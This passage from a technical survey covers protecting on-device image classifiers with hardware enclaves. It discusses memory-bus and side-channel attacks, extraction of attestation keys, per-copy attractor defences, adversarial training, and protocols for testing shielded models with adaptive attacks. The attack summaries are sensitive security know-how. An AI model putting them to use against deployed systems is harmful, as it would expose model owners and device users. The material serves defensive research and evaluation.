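| ASGARD | Runs the whole model, with its own access to the NPU | Software outside the enclave cannot read the model | From 1.4% faster to 6.1% slower than unprotected |

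The overheads are not directly comparable because those for TEESlice and AegisGuard are relative to other protected designs, while those for Amulet and ASGARD are relative to an unprotected model.

**TEESlice** runs its private slices in the enclave and a public backbone on the graphics processor. To keep the slices small, the developer first trains large ones, then shrinks them automatically while the accuracy loss stays below a set threshold. The finished model showed no statistically detectable difference in accuracy from one trained without splitting. Data still has to pass between the two processors many times, and the number of exchanges grows with the number of layers.

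*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), designed for large models on personal devices, starts from a similar split. Developers often adapt a public model by training adapters, small sets of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. Earlier designs put every adapter in the enclave. AegisGuard adds random noise during training to identify which adapters matter most for theft, puts only those in the enclave, and removes parts of them to save memory. A thief's copy reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the enclave held everything.

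**Amulet** turns the weights into random-looking matrices before the model runs. The enclave disguises each input to match, the graphics processor runs the disguised model, and the enclave restores the result. Each image takes two exchanges between the enclave and the processor, regardless of the model's depth. *Amulet* reports running 8 to 9 times as fast as a model kept entirely in the enclave, and includes a proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights.

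An attacker looking for adversarial examples may not need the original weights, though. They can run the disguised model and calculate a gradient with respect to the disguised input, but they don't know how the enclave turns pixels into that input. If the enclave disguised every image with the same linear operation, they could measure that operation with chosen inputs, as with Pelta's shield. They would also have to learn how disguised outputs correspond to labels, perhaps by training a small classifier on examples. Nobody seems to have tried this attack, and Amulet's proof about the weights doesn't show whether it would work.

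**ASGARD** avoids TrustZone's memory limit by using a hypervisor, a small program that runs below the operating system and isolates virtual machines from each other. The model runs in its own virtual machine, which had 512 MB of memory in the tests. The hypervisor gives this virtual machine direct control of the NPU and blocks the rest of the device from accessing either one.

Most of ASGARD's delay comes from operations that the NPU can't perform. When the NPU reaches one, it interrupts the main processor, and the virtual machine has to hand control to the normal operating system and then take it back. ASGARD groups these operations where their order allows. For one language model, this reduced the number of round trips from 38 to 20 and the slowdown from 34% to 3%. The tests covered six models on one kind of chip. The timings in the comparison with ShadowNet don't include the delay from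 passing messages in and out of the enclave.

All four systems aim to protect the model or its training data from theft. Their main results concern stolen copies, leaked information and speed, and none uses robust accuracy as a measure of success. The analysis of ASGARD, for instance, covers attempts to read the model but not adversarial examples. If ASGARD works as intended, an attacker who wants to make adversarial examples is limited to queries and substitute models, and the previous section showed how much those can achieve.

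### The owner as the attacker

Whether an enclave protects its secrets depends on who is attacking it. A remote attacker who has taken over a phone with malicious software can run programs, measure how long they take and perhaps control the operating system. The phone's owner, who is often the attacker in the situation Pelta addresses, can also open the case, attach instruments and damage a few devices while learning how.

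Many enclave designs do not defend against physical attacks. ASGARD does not encrypt its memory, so someone who can read the memory chips directly can read the model. The enclave starts only if the phone is still locked to its manufacturer's software, which stops an owner from simply installing a different hypervisor. The design also relies on all the software in TrustZone's secure world, since that software can read the hypervisor's memory. A bug in that software could expose the model even to a remote attacker.

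### Side channels

A side channel leaks information through how a computation runs, such as its timing, rather than through its output. An attacker against Pelta hardly needs one, because they can already see the shield's output and can use a few chosen images to recover the hidden matrix. Side channels matter more when the whole model is in the enclave.

**Memory access.** Encryption hides the data a processor reads, but not necessarily the memory addresses it reads from. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues demonstrate Membuster, a physical attack on server enclaves that records the addresses sent over the wires between processor and memory. They could observe only the requests that the processor's cache didn't answer.

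A memory access pattern usually reveals more about a network's architecture than about its weights, because an ordinary matrix multiplication reads the same addresses whatever the weights' values. Hardware that skips zeros is an exception. Suppose a unit applies a ReLU to $wx + b$. Its output becomes non-zero at $x = -b/w$, so an attacker who varies $x$ and sees the memory traffic change at that point learns the ratio of $b$ to $w$. With $w = 2$ and $b = -1$, the change comes at $x = 0.5$. Repeating this for each input of the unit gives its weights relative to one another, and therefore the direction of its gradient. Moon and colleagues cite an attack from 2018 that recovered ratios of this kind.

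Some attacks on memory access need no physical contact. Intel TDX protects a whole virtual machine instead of a single program, and Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built a tool, TDXRay, that shows a server's operator which 64-byte blocks of memory the protected machine uses. With it they recovered an encryption key, and they reconstructed users' prompts to a language model by following how the model's software looked up each word. TDXRay worked on all three generations of Intel server processor they tried. Intel's threat model excludes side channels of this kind. The result is less useful for finding adversarial examples, because an attacker looking for them already knows the input and wants the weights.

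An attacker who controls the operating system can time the NPU's interrupts and may be able to tell which operations ran between them, which would reveal the model's architecture. Some arithmetic also takes longer for certain values, so timing can leak information about the weights. In ASGARD, the normal operating system also controls the NPU's clock, and Moon and colleagues warn that an attacker might slow it down to make other leaks easier to measure. They knew of no attack that had used interrupts to extract weights.

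The power a chip draws varies slightly with the numbers it processes. Someone holding the device can guess several values for a hidden weight, predict how power use would vary over many known inputs for each guess, and keep the guess that best fits the measurements. The first layer is the most exposed because the attacker chooses its inputs exactly. Repeating the measurements averages out noise, and the device's owner can repeat them as often as they like.

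According to Moon and colleagues, most side-channel attacks on models recover the architecture or help to train a copy, and recovering the raw weights tends to require physical access. The device's owner has that access and may not need every weight, because an approximate gradient is often enough for PGD.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat its enclaves cheaply. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The table lists the three attacks and the processors each affects.

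| Attack | Memory | Technology affected | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

AMD's SEV-SNP technology protects whole virtual machines. The cost figure for WireTap comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the university where researchers developed the attack. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could buy and assemble. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

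WireTap and TEE.fail observe the encrypted data as it passes, while Battering RAM interferes with it. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally at first, then later redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025).

All three exploit the fact that current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. An observer can therefore tell when a value recurs and gradually match encrypted values to known ones. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that the older version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. Intel has discontinued that version, partly because it was slow. Chuang and colleagues explain that the newer scheme trades this resistance for capacity, since it can protect 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

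Matching encrypted values works best on data with few possible values, so model weights are a difficult target. But the attacker doesn't have to read the weights from memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false reports that passed as genuine. In a federated system that relied on these reports, an attacker could pose as an enclave and decrypt the shielded weights that the server sent. Compromising one machine would expose the shielded weights in every copy.

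AMD's attestation keys are also at risk, in this case from software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require opening the machine. It extracts the secret from which EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processor, derives its attestation key.

Intel and AMD don't intend to fix the physical attacks. Intel's notice about the newest one, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, in addition to the 3rd generation chips that the two earlier attacks targeted. Intel repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. Intel has also told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors.

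The main remedy available is to check where a machine is. In Sakurai's system, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. A remote party accepts an attestation only if the identifier matches a certificate, and this step adds about 5 milliseconds to the check. This works for a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre and wants proof that its software runs there. It doesn't help when the attacker is the organisation or person who manages the machine, as a participant in federated learning might be. The server could refuse all clients outside trusted data centres, but then phones and cars couldn't take part.

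None of the three memory-bus attacks targets phones. They rely on memory modules that plug into a slot, while phone makers usually solder the memory to the board or stack it on the processor, which leaves no easy place for an interposer. But TrustZone separates the secure world from the normal world without requiring the device to encrypt its memory, so an attacker who does reach the memory may find the secure world's data in readable form. The attacks are therefore direct evidence that shielded models are vulnerable when hospitals or companies run them on their own Intel or AMD servers, but they only suggest a possible risk for phones.

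### Graphics processors and newer Arm designs

A graphics processor with its own protected mode would remove the need to split a model. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential computing mode, and renting one in a data centre is a realistic way to run a whole model hidden from the operator, but buying one to protect a model on someone's own device isn't realistic. In June 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000, more than 15 times as much as an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer card that lacks the feature. *Amulet*, from December 2025, also finds that most processors with large protected memories are for cloud servers, not phones or laptops.

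The protected mode also depends on the rest of the machine. Chuang and colleagues used their forged Intel reports to present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and ran unprotected programs that still passed the check. TDXRay doesn't need to attack the graphics processor either, because it captures a prompt while the main processor is still preparing it.

For phones, the most relevant new design is Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an extension to its newer processors. CCA runs protected virtual machines called Realms, encrypts their memory and separates them from TrustZone's secure world. A bug in the secure world would no longer expose the model, and someone reading the memory chips would see only encrypted data. But if the encryption is deterministic, as it is on current servers, the same kind of bus attack could apply.

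Moon and colleagues expect ASGARD to work on CCA but had no hardware to test it on. Sakurai also had none in September 2026 and tested on an emulator. Samsung Research (2026) reported in slides that running on-device AI in a confidential virtual machine slowed it by about 10%, using models compressed to 4 or 8 bits per weight. If phones with CCA achieve something similar, speed will no longer be a good reason to leave most of a model outside the enclave.

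## Making copies differ and training for robustness

A shield is meant to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples, but a designer can also plan for attackers who find them anyway. One way is to give each device a slightly different model, so that an example crafted on one copy fails on the others. Another is to train the model so that fewer adversarial examples exist.

### A different copy for each buyer

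*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a seller who supplies one classifier to many buyers, one of whom wants to fool another buyer's copy. The malicious buyer can run about a million images through their own copy but sees only labels, and gets only a few tries on the victim copy. This setup assumes the seller hosts the model or puts all of it in an enclave or similar hardware.

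The simplest way to make copies differ is to train each from scratch with a different random seed. That took 3,800 seconds per copy for a mid-sized network on a data-centre graphics card, so a million copies would take about 120 years on one card. Zhang and colleagues instead train one model, $M$, and add a small component called an attractor, $R_k$, which the seller generates from a secret key $k$ for each buyer:

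$$M_k(x) = \frac{M(x) + R_k(x)}{\lVert M(x) + R_k(x) \rVert_1}.$$

The original model $M$ gives each class a score, and the attractor $R_k$ gives each class an extra score between 0 and 1. The best version of the attractor borrows a technique from digital watermarking. The key generates several random patterns for each class. The attractor multiplies the image by a pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds the results into a single number. The closer that number is to one of a set of evenly spaced points, the higher the extra score. A small change to the image moves the number towards or away from a point, so the extra score rises and falls steeply where $M$'s scores hardly change. An attack follows the steepest slope, which usually comes from the attractor.

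For example, suppose the original model gives a photograph 0.97 for "cat" and 0.03 for "dog", and every attractor adds about 0.5 to both. The attacker finds a small change that affects the attractor in their own copy:

| Class | Original model | Attacker's attractor | Attacker's total | Victim's attractor | Victim's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
| Dog | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

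The attacker's copy now answers "dog". The victim copy has different patterns, which the change hardly affects, so it still answers "cat".

Attractors were originally meant to detect attacks as well as misdirect them. In *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020) steered attacks towards places where a detector could recognise the result, and reported that this cut the success of one attack on CIFAR-10 to 1.9%. The version for buyers drops the detector. It may still allow an adversarial example to be traced to the copy it came from, because the example carries an imprint of that copy's patterns. Zhang and colleagues suggest this without testing it, but *Sitatapatra* (2019) tested a related defence that also gives each model its own key. A classifier trained on 5,000 adversarial examples could often identify the model an example came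 from, especially when the perturbation was large. The defence added 5% to 7% to the computation.

Lures can fail against an attacker who knows about them. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the detection rate of a similar defence to 0%. The defence's inventors then added randomness and more layers to stop his attack.

### How often examples carry over

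Zhang and colleagues ran label-only attacks on one copy and measured what percentage of the successful examples also fooled another. The table gives the results for the HopSkipJump and GeoDA attacks on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. If the copies were identical, every figure would be 100%.

| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10, GeoDA | Signs, HopSkipJump | Signs, GeoDA |
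|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.8% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Attractors | 2.5% | 9.2% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| Both | 2.5% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Attractors lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and by half a percentage point on the signs. Each copy needed 2 KB of extra storage, and classifying an image took 0.4 milliseconds longer than the usual 3.5. A variant that needs fewer resources, which adds part of each class's score to another class chosen by the key, did worse. Between 12% and 34% of the examples from these two attacks transferred to other copies.

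These rates probably understate the risk. HopSkipJump searches for the smallest change that fools the attacker's copy, so its examples lie just past that copy's class boundary, where a slight difference between copies is enough to make them fail on another copy. An attacker who wants examples to transfer would use the full perturbation limit. In the tests on split models described earlier, 61% of PGD examples from a substitute fooled the target, even though the attacker had intercepted no features.

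Attractors also do not remove the original model's adversarial examples. If a perturbation changes $M$'s scores for two classes from 0.97 and 0.03 to 0.03 and 0.97, it will fool nearly every copy, because attractors rarely differ enough between two classes to reverse such a lead. The attractors only make these examples harder to find, which is a form of gradient masking. An attacker could get around this by training a substitute on the local copy's labels, though none of the attacks in the table does so. The substitute should mostly learn $M$, because the attractors change few labels on ordinary images.

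### Attackers who pool their copies

Several buyers can combine their copies, or one buyer can buy several. Averaging the outputs of $n$ copies, before the final rescaling, gives

$$M(x) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{k_i}(x).$$

All the copies contain the same $M$, but their attractors pull in unrelated directions. If those pulls are independent, averaging over $n$ copies reduces their strength to roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of a single copy's, or about a quarter with 16 copies.

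Zhang and colleagues attacked such an average and kept only the images that fooled every pooled copy. The success rate on the victim copy rose roughly in line with the number of copies. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) expect the rate to reach 100% with enough copies, so they vary the attractor's weight with $M$'s confidence. When $M$'s top score is far ahead of the next, the attractor gets almost enough weight to change the label. When the two are nearly tied, it gets as much as possible without lowering accuracy on such images by more than about 0.5%. In between, it gets very little. With these weights, the success rate of the pooled attack levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies, and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.1%.

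The 15% figure is weak evidence of security. The test assumes that the attackers have reverse-engineered their copies and can see the parameters, but it still has them attack the model and the attractors together. Attackers with that much access could delete the attractors and run PGD on $M$.

The new weights also reduced HopSkipJump's success on the attacker's own copy from 97.5% to 44.3%, although $M$ had not become more robust. The comparison may also be unfair, because the follow-up limits perturbations to a Euclidean length of 1.0, but its figures for fixed attractors are identical to those in the earlier paper, which mentions no such limit.

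*Adaptive Attractors* also describes a pooled version of the Boundary attack. The attack used at most ten copies, too few to show whether its success would level off as more copies were added.

Zhang and colleagues propose borrowing anti-collusion codes from watermarking. These codes are designed to identify at least one member of a group that merges its copies. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) applies such codes to models whose owners average the weights of their copies, but it traces watermarks and does not address adversarial examples.

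### Why federated learning makes this hard

Attractors only work if the attacker can't separate them from the model. A federated client has to compute parameter gradients for $M$, so it normally sees $M$'s weights. Pelta hides the first layers but leaves the rest of $M$ in ordinary memory. An attacker could read $M$'s scores there, before the attractor's are added, and would then face only Pelta's shield. Queyrut and colleagues suggest that Pelta could be layered over per-copy attractors, but the attractors would add little unless the enclave also held the rest of the model.

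Giving clients models with different weights conflicts with federated learning, in which the server averages everyone's updates into one model. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured this conflict with 40 clients, each holding a different mix of CIFAR-10 classes. They ran ten steps of PGD on one client's model and tested the resulting images on the other clients' models. They allowed perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 4.5, compared with the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 1.72.

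| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack by another client |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 93% | 0% |
| Each client trains alone | 38% | 33% |
| Personalised models | 76% | 13% |

Clients that trained alone were hard to fool with adversarial examples made on each other's models, but their models were too inaccurate to be useful. The personalised method trains three shared models, and each client combines their outputs in proportions that suit its own data. This method's accuracy under attack was only 13%, perhaps because every client holds the same three models and only the proportions differ. An attacker could target all three at once, much as SAGA targets two.

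A simpler option is to let each client train the shared model a little further on its own data. Kim and colleagues found that this made attacks between clients less successful, but accuracy on unaltered inputs eventually fell as the models overfitted.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training reduces the number of perturbations that work, whoever looks for them and however they do it. It chooses the weights $\theta$ to minimise the loss under the worst permitted perturbation:

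$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

For each batch of training images, PGD searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that gives a high loss. The training step then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

In the two-input model from earlier sections, the score has the gradient (1, −3), so changing each input by 0.1 can shift the score by up to 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 0.4. At a score of −0.3, an attacker can change the label. If training moved the score to −0.5, or shrank the gradient to (0.5, −1), no permitted change would change the label, even if the attacker knew every weight.

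RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks such models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's models with ordinary ones. The leading CIFAR-10 model classified 75.28% of test images correctly under attack at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. That is a large improvement on the 47% that the model by Mądry and colleagues achieved in 2018, but still well below the leading model's 93.6% accuracy without an attack.

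RobustBench counts every test image, while the Pelta tests counted only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack. By Pelta's count, the leading RobustBench model keeps about 80% accuracy, even against an attacker who has the gradient. The shielded ViT-L/16 kept 90.6% under Auto-PGD, but only because the attacker lacked the gradient.

The averages for all the models Bunzel examined show that the leading model is exceptional. The last column compares each robust model with an ordinary model of the same architecture, where such a figure was available.

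| Benchmark | $\varepsilon$ | Robust models | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 8.5 points |

A plant-recognition app that lost 8 points of accuracy would misidentify about 8 more plants per 100 ordinary photographs, even if no one attacked it.

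Training also takes far more computation. Standard methods use ten PGD steps per batch, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update needs one more of each, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as usual. Robust accuracy on test images can peak partway through training and then fall, so developers have to keep checking it and save the best version. Classifying an image on the device takes no more computation than before if the architecture stays the same.

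One-step training needs only about two forward and two backward passes per batch, but it can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained with plain FGSM had 84.9% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A modified one-step method avoided this collapse, with 42.4% accuracy under attack and 79.8% ordinary accuracy.

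The protection is also specific to the kind of perturbation used in training. The digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues resisted attacks that capped the change to each pixel but failed against attacks that limited the Euclidean length of the whole change. A model trained on small pixel changes may therefore not resist stickers.

### Combining these measures with a shield

Adversarial training complements a shield because it still works after an attacker has recovered the layers the shield hides. The shield can then only add to the robust accuracy from training. Queyrut and colleagues left testing Pelta in combination with software defences to future work, so the evidence on how much the shield would add is indirect.

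Kim and colleagues adversarially trained the shared federated model, which raised accuracy under attack by another client from 0% to 30%. Accuracy was 77% against an outsider who had to craft examples on a separately trained model. The 47-point difference suggests how much a perfect shield might add, but it is probably too high, because the outsider's model apparently had no adversarial training. In the tests by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was only about 14 points higher when the attacker lacked the exact weights but had a substitute with the same adversarial training.

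Adversarial training might make a deep shield easier to bypass. Gomes found that successive attack steps on a PGD-trained network pointed in more consistent directions than those on an undefended one. An attacker who would otherwise have to measure the shield's Jacobian at each step might therefore be able to reuse one measurement for several steps. The network's added robustness would still limit what the attacker gained.

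Kim and colleagues also combined adversarial training with personalised models. Accuracy under attack by another client rose from 30% to 48%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 80% to 66%. Pooling perturbations from several clients did little to weaken this combination. Clients with spare computing power can generate extra adversarial examples to make up for clients that lack it, such as phones. Queyrut and colleagues warn, however, that federated adversarial training may help a malicious server reconstruct clients' data.

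Separately trained copies also remain useful after a shield fails, because the attacker recovers the gradient of only one version. Suppose a developer trains $m$ versions and distributes them at random. If an adversarial example always fools its own version and fools each of the others with probability $t$, its chance of fooling a random device is

$$\frac{1}{m} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big)t.$$

With ten versions, that is about 15% if $t$ is 6%, as in the HopSkipJump tests, but 64% if $t$ is 60%. Training more versions therefore helps little unless transfer between them is low.

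In *What's in the box?!*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) trained a set of models jointly to reduce the transfer of adversarial examples between them. On CIFAR-10, their models had higher average robust accuracy than an adversarially trained set, without losing accuracy on unmodified images. Zhang and colleagues note that the experiments used only six models, and that the computation needed for joint training grows with the square of the number of models. With six models, an attacker's copy matches a random victim's about 17% of the time.

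## Testing a shielded model

A robust-accuracy figure for a shielded model means little unless the attacker in the test seriously tried to get around the shield. The attacker in Pelta's evaluation never tried to learn the hidden layers. In a better test, the attacker would have everything the threat model allows and try several ways of using it.

### Fix the claim before testing

The designer first finalizes the shield's design and writes a claim that a test could prove wrong. Athalye and colleagues recommend stating the accuracy, the perturbation limit and the attacker's access in such a claim. The plant-recognition app already has a description of its attacker, who can run 12 million queries a week, so the designer adds the perturbation limit and the accuracy: "At $\varepsilon = 0.031$, other phones still correctly classify at least 60% of the images they classified correctly before the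 attack."

This claim treats the hidden weights as a secret. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that a good secret must be easy for the defender to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to a network's output, which an attacker can find by subtraction. An affine shield has the same weakness, and its weights are also hard to replace in a finished product because that means retraining at least part of the model and updating every copy. A tester should therefore try to extract the weights instead of assuming that attackers can't.

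If the designer changes the shield after seeing the results, the tester has to design new attacks for the new version.

### Three controls

The controls and the attacks should all use the same images, for example 1,000 that the model classifies correctly.

- **The unshielded model under a white-box attack.** Run PGD for 1,000 steps from at least ten random starting points, then run Auto-PGD. Double the number of steps and check whether any more images fool the model. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. The Pelta tests used 20.
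- **Random noise of the same size.** Try at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. In half of them, change every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$, as attacks often do. For 1,000 images, that makes 10 million forward passes, or 33 minutes on a graphics card that classifies 5,000 images a second.
- **The whole model as a black box.** Hide every layer from the attack program, return only what a full enclave would return, and run the query and substitute attacks listed below.

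Let $R$ be the robust accuracy under the best possible attack in each setting. Then

$$R_{\text{white}} \le R_{\text{shield}} \le R_{\text{black}} \le R_{\text{noise}},$$

because an attacker who sees more can always ignore the extra information.

Suppose an unshielded model has 1% robust accuracy under white-box attack and 65% under black-box attack, and a tester measures 90% with a partial shield. The shield seems to add 89 points over the white-box control, but an attacker who ignored the visible layers would reduce accuracy to 65%, so at least 25 of those points reflect a weak attack. The shielded model's true robust accuracy is between 1% and 65%, and the further it falls below 65%, the more the visible layers help the attacker. The white-box control can't show this, since almost any obstacle makes a model look better than one with no protection.

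In their study of partial enclaves, Zhang and colleagues turned this comparison into a rule for choosing a shield. Let $S(C)$ be the attacker's success against configuration $C$, and $S_{\text{black}}$ the success against a fully hidden model. The best configuration is the cheapest one that satisfies

$$|S(C) - S_{\text{black}}| < \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest gap the designer will accept. They measured cost as the share of the model's computation that runs in the enclave.

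Researchers found no way to predict the best configuration without running the attacks. They protected the network AlexNet against theft by hiding its layers in the enclave, starting from the output end. This meant running 39.44% of the computation in the enclave for two datasets and all of it for two others. A designer therefore has to repeat the test for each model and dataset.

### Attacks and budgets

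The table lists the attacks in roughly the order a tester should try them. The budgets are suggested starting points, based on the resource use reported in earlier sections.

| Attack | Starting budget | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recovery of an affine shield | 5 passes for ViT-L/16; up to 150,529 for any affine shield on a 224 by 224 image | Check the recovered matrix on 100 new images, then run PGD with it |
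| Public weights in place of the hidden layers | No queries, using every public model that fits | Train the borrowed layers further on the enclave's outputs |
| Trained stand-in for the hidden layers | 72,000 recorded images, then 1,000 PGD steps from ten starting points | Double the recorded images and try another architecture |
| Queries with scores | 10,000 per image with Square Attack | Raise to 100,000 and add NES |
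| Queries with labels only | 100,000 per image with HopSkipJump | Raise to the full budget on a sample of images |
| Substitute without visible features | 50,000 labelled images | Add more substitutes and attack them together |
| Substitute with visible features | The same 50,000 images | Match features at several different layers |

Direct recovery comes first because it takes little effort and can be conclusive. If the recovered matrix predicts the enclave's output for new images, the white-box result applies to the shielded model too.

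The two kinds of substitute should use the same images and architecture, so that any difference in success comes from the features. Carlini and colleagues advise making substitutes as similar to the target as possible, and also suggest trying an adversarially trained one.

A query budget should reflect how many queries one attacker can make on one image. At 20 images a second, a phone can make 100,000 queries in 83 minutes, which is well within an attacker's reach. Testing 1,000 images with that many queries each would take the phone 58 days, but a graphics card that runs 5,000 images a second would take under six hours. The claim above also allows an attacker to use a week's 12 million queries on a single image. The tester can try that on 20 of the images on which every other attack failed, which takes about 13 hours on the same card.

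### Adapting the attacks to the shield

Testing a shielded model against a fixed list of attacks isn't enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke or weakened 13 published defences, although the designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive attacks. Many designers reuse an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss, adding complexity only when that fails, and concentrating on the parts that the defence depends on, which in a shielded model are the shielded layers.

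One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, is a close precedent because it hides gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values it keeps, so the gradient is valid only very close to the point where the attacker computes it. Its inventors tested it against attacks of 20 to 40 steps and against adversarial examples made on separately trained copies. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, they reported 13.1% accuracy for the defence alone and 50.0% with adversarial training.

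Tramèr and colleagues reduced those figures to 0% and 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed versions of the image at each of 100 steps. Adversarial training would have done much better without k-Winners-Take-All, because a model learns little from a training attack that rarely finds adversarial examples. A designer who combines adversarial training with a shield should therefore turn the shield off during training, so that the training attack uses the true gradients.

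The same case shows the limits of testing with substitutes alone. Tramèr and colleagues observe that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below 50%. Some newer transfer attacks, such as OPS, do much better, but a failed transfer attack is still weak evidence that a model is robust.

Recent work doesn't offer a standard procedure for testing a shielded model. As *Dashed Line Defense* noted, few researchers have studied adaptive attacks without full access to the model, so people testing shields have fewer existing attacks to copy than people testing white-box defences.

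### Check that the attacks work

When an attack fails, the tester needs to know whether the model was robust or the attack was weak. This is easier to find out with a shielded model, because the white-box control identifies images that have adversarial examples and the shield doesn't remove those examples. If an attack on the shielded model fails on one of these images, it has missed an example that exists.

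Running each gradient attack with the adjoint of an unrelated image, as suggested earlier for Pelta, shows whether the attack's success depends on the adjoint.

An adversarially trained model may have few known adversarial examples to check against. In that case, the tester can plant some by retraining the model's last layer, as in the earlier test of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, give these steps for each test image:

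1. Generate many slightly altered versions well inside the perturbation limit, and one or more exactly at the limit.
2. Run them through the model and record the values that enter its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that answers "no" for all the versions inside the limit, including the original, and "yes" for those at the limit.
4. Run the attack on the changed model. At least one image within the limit gets the answer "yes", so a good attack should find one.

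Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They compare it with a random search that uses about the same number of queries, because the test means little if random search also does well. If the shield leaves the last layer visible, an outside reviewer can run this test without knowing the hidden weights. To build the new layer, the reviewer needs only the recorded values, which they can get by running the images through the device.

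The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. In one case, the attack found only 4% of the planted examples. The code from that defence's inventors let batch normalisation keep updating its averages during the attack, which changed the model. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The same mistake would be easy to make with Pelta's ResNet shield, which includes batch normalisation.

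An evaluation can pass the test and still be flawed, as two were. In one, the attack moved each image away from the model's predicted label instead of away from the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

### Test on a separate victim copy

The tester should save each adversarial example as an ordinary 8-bit image and submit it to a second device with its own enclave. An example counts as a success only if that device gives a wrong answer. This rules out examples that stop working when the file format rounds their pixel values or when another chip does the arithmetic slightly differently. The test set should not include images used to train stand-ins and substitutes.

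If the copies differ, the tester should try each example on several of them and report the average success rate. If the model uses randomness, a single wrong answer could be due to chance. In some of their attacks on randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues counted an example as a success only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

If a model is randomised, unaltered images need repeated runs too. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a randomised digit classifier that got some unaltered images wrong 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could fool it by submitting one of those images repeatedly until it made a mistake.

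### What to report

Single accuracy figures hide most of what a designer needs to know. The report should show how the attacks' success changes with each of these quantities:

| Quantity | Range to plot | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | From one to the full budget | Success has levelled off by the end |
| Computing time | Time to prepare the attack, then time per image | An attacker can afford both |
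| Perturbation size | From zero until every image fools the model | Success never falls as the limit grows |
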